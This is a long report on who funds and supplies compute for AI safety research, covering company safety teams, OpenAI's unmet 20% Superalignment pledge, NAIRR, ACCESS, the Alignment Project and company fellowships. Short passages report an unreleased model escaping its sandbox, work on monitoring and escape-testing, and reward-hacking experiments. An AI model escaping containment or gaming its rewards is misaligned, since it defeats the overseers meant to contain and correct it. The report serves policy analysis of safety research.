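A funder can also commit money now and decide later how much to spend on compute. The conditional $52 million in the Resolution grant works roughly this way, since the group can receive more if its need for compute grows. Like any grant in dollars, though, it will buy less compute if prices rise.

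## Can safety research inside companies fill the gap?

Safety teams inside AI companies can run experiments that few outsiders could afford, using models that outsiders cannot access. Anthropic alone may give safety research compute that would cost about a billion dollars a year to rent. But managers can cut a team's share in the next budget, and outsiders cannot yet verify the few figures that companies publish. A company's own researchers are also badly placed to check its claims, and they have less reason to study questions whose answers would not improve its products.

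### How a company divides its compute

Inside an AI company, managers ration compute. Researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI gave one safety team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects.

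A safety team with a budget like this does not have to outbid anyone for chips, but the company cannot use the team's GPU-hours to serve customers or train its next model. The more those hours would earn elsewhere, the more a manager gives up by granting the team's request.

Other kinds of research also have to compete with products. Ten current and former OpenAI employees told The Irish Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers working on other things often had their requests refused or received too little compute to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute, with hundreds of projects proposed by researchers themselves. Both accounts could be true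 if most of that research is about language models. Chen's claim also does not separate safety research from work that makes models more capable.

A company that wants to do more safety research can take the compute from its customers or from its capability research, which makes models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice during a period of very rapid AI progress. Taking compute from customers worsens their service now but keeps new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each generation of models for longer and makes customers wait longer for better ones. If customers would gain a lot from finishing the most advanced models, a delay would make them miss out on large benefits, so the compute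 should come from customers. If they would gain less, some should come from capability research too.

In Gan's main example, taking compute from customers and doing most of the safety work early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these results are not forecasts. The model also has a regulator who tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, whereas a company's managers also have to consider revenue and competitors, and might prefer to take compute from neither source.

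### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

The wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this was 100 chips. The team would have 20 chips for four years on the most generous reading, and five on the 5% reading. Once OpenAI had grown to 400 chips, it could have kept its promise while giving the team only 5% of its compute on the first reading, or just over 1% on the second.

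The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work, the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives had routinely refused its flex requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

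Five of the sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

In 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. If the 1–2% refers to a share of chips or GPU-hours, the team's share of processing power was even smaller.

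OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and emphasized testing the models it was developing. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for profitable work, but does not give its own figure for the team's share. According to the passage, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

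Leike is the only named source for the shortfall, and some of the anonymous sources may have spoken to both publications. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while *The New Yorker*'s compared it with the company's total compute. In both accounts, the team got far less than it expected, but OpenAI has not published anything that would settle the matter.

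### Counting papers and people

Outsiders can count the safety research that companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this, building on a collection by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The count includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI and excludes the reports that companies publish with new models.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
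|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The count treats a short study and a year-long project as equal, and it doesn't show how much other research each company does.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead estimated the share of each lab's publications that were about safety. Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, even though the institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's output on other topics may have grown even faster. A commenter also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment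 blog, which Finke had not included.

A bigger problem, as another commenter noted, is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. This makes safety look like a larger share of their work on language models than it is. DeepMind's many science papers make its safety share look smaller, so the three companies' shares are hard to compare.

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems but are hard to get. For the Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for finding faults.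 It must also have missed people whose online profiles don't mention safety.

Three of the companies told the columnist that the figure was too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its main teams, so the estimate of 119 safety staff there was much too small. The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had more than ten people, working on the immediate safety of its products.

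The institute also has a panel of seven experts grade companies on safety. In July 2026, the panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. The panel also graded how well companies are preparing to control AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. This grade combines a company's own safety research with its strategy, its monitoring of internal models and its support for outside researchers, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company does little research. None of the 37 indicators measures how much compute companies' safety teams get. The institute relies on what companies disclose and cannot verify most of it.

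### The first disclosed compute share

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12% (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

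The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If the split was similar in July, safety research got about 3.6% of its total compute. That share of the roughly 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is about 43,000, which is roughly as many as Coefficient Giving's billion dollars would rent for a year and more than 500 times the CAIS cluster.

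This estimate combines figures from different dates, and a single week may not be typical. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, since some safety work, such as stopping models from cheating on coding tests, also improves the product. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

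*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter system. Each company would keep a database of all the GPU-hours it used, including details such as the type of work, user, chip and model. It would then sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think companies could get around the basic version, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to show whether a company had halved its capability research. But if the error is six percentage points, it is as large as the entire share that Anthropic reported for safety.

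### What the 2026 pauses changed

OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable share, although it greatly changed how it used compute in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold at the time (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

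OpenAI also said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is the same number as in the 2023 pledge, but that compute was for the Superalignment team, which was supposed to discover how to control future models that people might be unable to supervise. Monitoring tracks what models do and can stop an agent before it causes harm.

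By November, OpenAI had rebuilt its internal research systems and was using teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and then to public release. These precautions show that a company can quickly spend a lot on safety when its own systems are at risk. They are weaker evidence that it will pay for research whose benefits are years away or go mostly to others.

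### What company teams can and cannot replace

Company teams have a clear advantage when a study needs an unreleased model or a company's own training system, as some of Anthropic's work with automated researchers did. A pre-training run of 20,000 GPU-hours would also be a routine expense for them, and a fleet of 43,000 H100s could finish it in about half an hour.

Companies also have some reason to share what they find, because publishing helps them recruit scientists and reassure regulators. But a company has less reason to pay for research that mainly benefits its competitors. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was meant to keep a model safe even after strangers had downloaded and fine-tuned it. A company that never releases its weights would gain much less from that work than the developers and users of open models.

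A company also cannot provide an independent check on itself. Anthropic could have repeated its reward-hacking experiment on open models at little cost, as Golechha and colleagues did, but readers would still have had to trust its choice of what to test and publish. The outside team could not settle the question for Claude without Anthropic's help. In-house and outside research together can answer a question like that better than either can alone.

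Researchers may also find it hard to criticise the company that employs them. In 2024, Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements. In October 2026, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work" (KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*).

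Outsiders invited by a company to test its models are somewhat freer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. The evaluation group METR published its findings after such a review and said OpenAI's changes had not affected its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what testers find and has the final say over the content.

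Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has said it will do the same (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). These evaluators could check how much compute a safety team actually gets, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2023. But their job is to monitor the companies' safety practices, and a university group with its own research question would still need chips and a model to study.

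## How do governments and foundations give out compute?

Researchers usually get free compute by submitting a written application that explains what they want to run and how many GPU-hours it will take. Reviewers judge the request, and successful applicants get time on a public supercomputer or cloud credits. The main American programmes give enough compute for most fine-tuning studies and occasionally for a pre-training run. However, they support many subjects besides safety, and a large request can take months. Two important sources devoted to safety, the CAIS cluster and Britain's Alignment Project, were closed to most new applicants when they last announced their terms.

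### Safety's place in NAIRR

NAIRR began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot led by the NSF. It has no large computer of its own, so a committee matches researchers with time on existing supercomputers, most of them at universities, or with credits that companies have donated.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, open until March 2024, was aimed mainly at research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (Dillon, 2024). Under the pilot's early instructions, projects had six months. A broader call followed in May 2024, with awards lasting a year. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists 13 focus areas, one of which covers AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Others include cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing.

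*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the pilot's six priority areas as of September 2025, none of which mentions safety by name. The closest is research on AI methods that help scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Reviewers consider how well a request fits these areas, and other projects get only secondary consideration. An interpretability study fits easily. A group studying deception could reasonably present its work as research on trust, but whether it fits would depend more on the reviewer.

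NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many were about safety. Of the five projects that NSF highlighted for NAIRR's second anniversary, one tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another was the National Deep Inference Fabric. The other three were about crop pests, cervical cancer and untying knots. Five showcase projects are weak evidence about the rest, but somebody could work out safety's share from the title, abstract and resources awarded that the pilot publishes for each project.

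### What the $35 million pays for

In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a NAIRR operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will run a national web portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data, and train and support users, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

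NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids, rules out using the center's $35 million to acquire or operate the hardware that research projects use. The center also can't use the money to run competitions for new computing resources. At October's transaction price, $35 million would have rented 12.8 million H100-hours.

The chips that NAIRR gives out are paid for from other budgets. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-class chips at federally supported centres, 608 of them in Texas and 456 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Running day and night, they would provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year. NAIRR shares some of these machines with ACCESS and other programmes. It has been adding about 360 research teams and educators a year,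 and each could have an average of 33,000 hours if NAIRR had the machines to itself. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reports that a shortage of GPUs limits both experienced users and beginners.

Companies have promised more. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes the neocloud's gift of one million H100-hours, enough for 50 pre-training runs of 20,000 hours each. NSF also lists $24 million of cloud computing from Nvidia and $20 million of credits from Microsoft. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. At $5,600 per long-task evaluation, as in the earlier example, the full $1 million would pay for almost 180 evaluations.

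Researchers can't always apply for the compute a company has promised. Michael and Middelkoop listed Nvidia's cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as paused in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues listed the same three as "on pause" in January 2026.

Public money isn't guaranteed either. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. The operations center will depend on the NSF's priorities and available funds, and its performance will be reviewed after two years. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes.

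### Does the money go back to the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has objected that public money spent on compute for researchers would go to the large cloud companies. A programme meant to make researchers less dependent on those companies could then give the companies another reliable customer.

NAIRR has mostly avoided this so far. Its operations award goes to two university centres, the federally supported H100s are largely at universities, and the companies donated their credits. But Nvidia makes those chips, so a similar public cluster still sends a lot of money to a very large company. Donations also create some dependence, because a group that has built its experiments around one company's cloud has to move them or start paying when the free credits stop.

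Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Marketplace in *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that the US needs new public infrastructure and will probably have to subsidise commercial providers as well. Most federal supercomputers are poorly suited to cutting-edge AI, according to the same report.

Khandelwal and colleagues' figures show that owning chips is cheaper than renting them for anyone who keeps them busy. A national cluster with a queue should easily keep its chips busy, so AI Now's objection has merit where demand is steady. Renting makes more sense for a project that needs a newer chip for a month.

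### From a proposal to the first job

Suppose a university group wants to pre-train six small language models, each on a different version of the same text, to see which one learns to deceive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* needed 790 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so six would take 4,740. The group adds about a quarter for failed jobs and asks NAIRR for 6,000 GPU-hours.

NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the call is open to American universities, non-profits and government bodies, and to start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Most resources don't require American citizenship, but everybody on the project has to work through an eligible organisation in the United States and use its email address. An independent safety researcher would therefore need to find an eligible organisation to host them.

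The proposal can be up to three pages long, and roughly a third of it should explain the resources the group needs. Michael and Middelkoop mainly advise applicants to show their arithmetic. In one of their examples, the applicants request 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cite earlier experiments that used 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours each, but don't say how many experiments the new project involves. In another example, which Michael and Middelkoop call excellent, the applicants measure 500 A100-hours for a single training run and multiply by the number of runs to reach 50,000 hours.

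Reviewers may forgive a small arithmetic error. A third example, also rated excellent, is a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits based on a monthly bill of $1,335, but its token counts and prices come to $1,375.

A group that has never used the machine should test its code there first. NAIRR offers start-up awards of up to three months for this. Applicants need only fill in an online form, and they get an answer within two weeks. A group that applies on 1 March could be running tests by early April and submit its full proposal by the monthly deadline of 15 May.

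At least two reviewers then assess the proposal's method, its estimate of GPU-hours, the team's experience and whether the group needs NAIRR. If they approve the proposal, a committee with a member from every resource provider chooses a machine and may reduce the hours. A group that wants only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the other partners, which could be useful if it's looking for faults in one of their models.

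The group should hear by mid-August and get access one to three weeks later, so its first full training job would start in late August or early September. Training all six models on 64 chips would take about four days, plus time in the machine's queue.

So the group might wait six months for four days of computing. The review can take three of those months, though the stated limit used to be shorter. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, from the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, says that requests received by the 15th would have an outcome by the end of the month. The current three-month limit may include steps that the older one left out, and some applicants presumably hear sooner. A group with about $16,400 to spare could instead rent 6,000 H100-hours at October's transaction price and start as soon as it found the chips.

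The award lasts 12 months. In return, the group has to write short progress reports and publish its findings. It should also make its models and data public as far as possible. This suits most safety research, but the group needs to consider whether to release a model that has learned something dangerous. NAIRR stores data only while the project lasts, so the group has to move its six models elsewhere before the award ends.

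### ACCESS and the need for experience

The NSF's older programme, ACCESS, gives researchers credits to exchange for time on particular machines. Applicants don't need an existing grant. The programme has four tiers, and larger requests require more paperwork. Explore gives up to 400,000 credits for a short project description, and a graduate student can lead the application. Discover gives up to 1.5 million for a one-page proposal, and Accelerate gives up to 3 million for a three-page proposal that a panel reviews. Maximize has no fixed limit, but applicants write a much longer proposal and can apply only twice a year.

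The value of a credit depends on the machine. In a teaching example from Michael and Middelkoop, an hour on half an A100 at Indiana's Jetstream2 uses 32 units, so an hour on a whole A100 uses 64. If one credit equals one unit, Explore provides 6,250 A100-hours and Accelerate about 47,000. *In-Training Defenses* used about 1,000 GPU-hours on A100s and smaller cards, so Explore, the easiest tier to get, would have covered the study several times over.

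ACCESS supports every science that needs a supercomputer, and there's no obvious figure for AI safety's share here either. There's also no obvious figure for its share of a smaller offer from the Department of Energy. *DOE Opens Free Supercomputer Access for AI Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) describes awards of up to 10,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 40,000 GPU-hours. These awards are for AI in scientific discovery, so most safety projects would be a poor fit.

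Allen and Taufer found that most users of the national machines work at the universities that do the most research. The rules for large requests probably contribute. NAIRR's reviewers want evidence that a team has already worked at a similar scale, and a team whose university has a big cluster can easily provide it. Rich universities also employ people who know how to apply. Columbia, for instance, tells its researchers which staff can help them choose a machine. Government Technology reports that many researchers don't know where to start.

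Start-up awards and the Explore tier are sensible remedies, since a team can use a small award to collect the evidence for a larger one. NAIRR has helped some researchers. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University needed more compute for his work on farm robots than his campus had, and got it through NAIRR from a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh. Feng Liu's group at Stevens Institute of Technology cut a model's training time from a few weeks to a few days. But individual cases can't show whether NAIRR has changed who gets most of the hours.

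### Britain's supercomputer

In *Future of compute review*, a submission to a British government review, a group of AI governance experts asked for more academic compute, especially for safety and security research and for beneficial uses of AI. They expected the extra compute to improve outside scrutiny of commercial research. They also suggested giving academics access to trained models through APIs.

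Britain has since built the AI Research Resource, a small group of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 GH200s, which could supply nearly 48 million GPU-hours a year. It has four times as many H100-class chips as the American centres on NAIRR's list combined. The government plans to make the whole resource twenty times larger by 2030.

On paper, that's enough for almost 2,400 safety pre-training runs a year. But medical researchers, climate scientists and companies also want time on the machine, and the government doesn't seem to have reserved a fixed share for safety. Anyone who gets time on Isambard-AI can use a much larger machine than most academics can, but its size alone doesn't improve a safety researcher's chances of getting that time.

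### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds only research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they don't). UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

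Alignment Project grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can combine cash, cloud credits and advice from UK AISI's researchers. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. UK AISI's *How to apply* also invited independent teams, but the eligibility form in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for an institution, a registered non-profit or a company, so a researcher working alone might have had to join or set up one of these first.

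UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted applicants and 60 grants. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with 19% of NSF proposals in 2025. The average grant was about £450,000.

UK AISI judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the project looked deliverable with its team and budget. First-stage applications could include up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. UK AISI planned to assess these applications in one week, which meant more than a hundred a day. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, and a separate panel made the final assessment.

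UK AISI planned to decide in November 2025 but announced the awards on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the application deadline, though successful teams may have heard earlier. UK AISI normally pays each month for work already done, so a group that rents its own GPUs has to cover the bill first. Cloud credits avoid this problem, which gives a small non-profit a reason to prefer them to cash.

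Not all of the projects need much compute. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems. Another, at Stanford, will test a more predictable training method "at meaningful scale", which should need many more GPU-hours. The £27 million therefore funds safety research, which can include paying for compute. UK AISI hasn't given a separate total for the credits.

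AI companies are among the funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) and said in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that its money does not influence the selection process, but UK AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. An applicant planning to criticise a funder might reasonably ask who will read the proposal, though the guidance doesn't mean that OpenAI influenced any of the awards.

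In February, UK AISI promised to open a second round in the summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The page doesn't explain the change. More than 700 applications had failed in the first round, and anyone improving theirs for the summer had no second round to enter.

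### EuroHPC and CalCompute

EuroHPC, through which the European Union and its member states share supercomputers, had chosen sites for 19 AI Factories by October 2025. These combine AI computers with training and technical help. Some use existing machines, and others need new ones. They are mainly meant for start-ups and small companies, which can apply for up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast route and for more through a slower one. Scientists apply through separate calls. Safety researchers are eligible if their project suits a call, but the programme wasn't set up specifically for them.

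California's CalCompute is still a plan. SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, set up a group to design a public cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The state would then have to find the money and buy the chips.

Marketplace's report on the plan shows why some safety researchers want it. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, wants to do research without needing the help or approval of large technology companies. Her organisation relies on grants and donated cloud services.

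### The CAIS cluster and foundation grants

CAIS approves only projects on the safety of machine learning for its cluster, so safety researchers don't have to compete with other sciences for it. It excludes projects that make a system safer merely by making it more capable. It is particularly interested in research into how models withstand attacks and how people can see what models are doing.

An approved project has no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Access lasts until a review point in February, June or October, just after the deadlines for major conferences. Researchers can ask for one or two of the four-month periods between reviews and then apply for an extension. The lead researcher can add four collaborators without further approval. People on training programmes and others early in their careers usually get access to only a few of the machines.

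A single job on the CAIS cluster can run for at most 48 hours, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. A job that used all 256 A100s for 48 hours would get 12,288 A100-hours, equal to about 3,840 H100-hours. A pre-training run of 20,000 H100-hours would therefore have to stop and restart at least five times, unless CAIS staff agreed to a longer slot. These rules suit a cluster used mostly for fine-tuning, since one large run could otherwise hold up everybody else for weeks. CAIS also warns that users may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before a conference deadline.

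Getting access to the CAIS cluster has become difficult. In early 2025, CAIS stated on its application form that it wasn't accepting applications and that its limited capacity was mainly for professors. By September 2025, it was taking new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. These researchers get money from Schmidt Sciences and compute from CAIS, so the foundation doesn't have to run its own cluster.

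Few other foundations seem to set money aside purely for compute. More often, compute is one item in a larger grant. For example, part of Coefficient Giving's award to Resolution depends on how much compute the group needs. The Omidyar Network's $500,000 pledge to NAIRR also covers staff time and expertise.

### The awards in GPU-hours

The table converts these awards to H100-hours by peak speed, counting 256 A100s as 80 H100s. For the Alignment Project, it converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, and uses October's price of $2.74 an hour.

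| Award | As given | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore, maximum | 400,000 credits | about 2,000 |
| ACCESS Discover, maximum | 1.5 million credits | about 7,300 |
| Department of Energy, maximum | 40,000 A100-hours | 12,500 |
| ACCESS Accelerate, maximum | 3 million credits | about 14,600 |
| NAIRR, sample request | 50,000 A100-hours | about 15,600 |
| Alignment Project, smallest grant | £50,000 | about 24,000 |
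| Alignment Project, average grant | £450,000 | about 220,000 |

The NAIRR figure is a sample request, not a limit, and some projects may get more. The Alignment Project's figures greatly overstate the compute a team would get, because most of its grants also have to pay people. A team that spent a tenth of an average grant on GPUs would get about 22,000 GPU-hours.

Any of these awards would cover a study like *Steering RL Training*, which needed roughly 2,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, although Explore would leave no spare compute for mistakes. Pre-training is much harder to cover. The sample NAIRR request is too small for even one of the 20,000-GPU-hour runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, and comparing five such models would take more than six times the sample request.

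## What do AI and chip companies offer outside researchers, and on what terms?

AI companies usually offer outside safety researchers about $1,000 of API credits. Far fewer people get a fellowship with roughly $15,000 a month for compute, and a few evaluation groups have recently gained access to unreleased models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also give money to funds that other people run, and Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million of compute. In most of these arrangements, the company decides who gets help and can usually withdraw it at any time.

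### Credits and fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a credit programme for safety researchers and a fellowship, on similar terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | $1,000, rarely more | up to $1,000, valid for a year |
| Review of credit applications | monthly | every three months |
| Length of fellowship | four months | just under five months |
| Fellow's compute | about $15,000 a month | about $15,000 a month |
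| Fellow's stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |

At the API prices assumed earlier, $1,000 pays for three of the short-question tests, or 89 of the 500 attempts in the long-task evaluation. That is enough for a pilot study but not for a thorough test of an agent.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) restricts the credits to safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and replies only to the successful ones. It can reject a proposal for any reason without explanation, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether to change the topic or simply try again.

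OpenAI particularly wants to support researchers who are at an early stage or have little money or institutional backing. Its programme is slower, though. Someone who applies in October waits for the December review, and then up to four weeks after the decision for the credits. OpenAI also lists interpretability among its areas of interest, including how models work mechanistically, but API credits are little help with that. The same $1,000 would rent an H100 for about 365 hours at October's transaction price, which is more useful to someone studying the internals of an open-weight model.

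Both programmes cover only models on public sale, and neither exempts researchers from the company's usage policy. This is awkward for red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because their prompts can look just like a real attacker's. Anthropic's enforcement team acts against accounts that break the rules too often, whatever the reason. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, which gives well-connected groups an advantage. People who specialise in getting round a model's safeguards can apply to a separate bug bounty scheme. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

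Anthropic says it has to keep a free, high-volume programme manageable and its systems safe. That seems reasonable when thousands of strangers can apply, since a blanket exemption for safety researchers would attract people who only pretend to be researchers. It is a weaker reason to refuse an exemption to an established university laboratory, which Anthropic could check once and then trust for years.

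The fellowships are much more generous. At October's price, $15,000 a month rents about 5,500 H100-hours, enough to run seven or eight chips continuously. Academics in the 2024 survey typically had four GPUs for a few days. Over four months, a fellow could rent about 21,900 hours, just enough for one pre-training run like those in *Alignment Pretraining*.

At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor's help. Anthropic says over 200 people have taken part since early 2025. If all of them had received the current rate for four months, their compute funding would total about $12 million. According to Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts, fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, so they receive money and advice but generally not Claude's weights.

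OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and does not give them access to its internal systems. The stipend and compute figures come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* because OpenAI's announcement doesn't include them.

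Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. The figure in the older posting was over 80%, but it counted papers produced, which may include unpublished ones, and the newest fellows have had little time to publish. More than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic, so the fellowship also serves as recruitment. This helps explain why the company spends so much more on each fellow than on a researcher who only wants credits.

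Google's most recent offer is for science rather than safety. The News article *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* describes $3 million of cloud credits for up to 200 European scientists, or $15,000 each if all places are filled. The scientists also get Google's specialised models for subjects such as proteins and weather. The European Commission chooses the recipients, so Google has less control over who benefits than Anthropic and OpenAI have over their fellowships.

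### Nvidia's gift to Britain

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million of compute over five years for British research on agentic safety and security, which covers the risks from AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to CNA, Britain has no major AI developer but wants a leading role in evaluating AI and managing its risks.

Nvidia will provide $50 million of compute a year. Most of it will go to the wider British safety and security community, and some will support work with three university groups. BOLD, led by Oxford, studies how AI systems can learn and adapt alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, is exploring new open-source designs for AI. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

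Nvidia will pay its cloud partners in Britain to provide the compute to researchers. When Nvidia announced the gift, it had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms, so research groups could not plan experiments around the compute.

Nvidia has not explained how it values the compute, and the number of chips depends heavily on the method it uses. The table shows what $50 million a year would rent at three of the prices from October.

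| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours a year | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74, paid to neoclouds | 18.2 million | about 2,080 |
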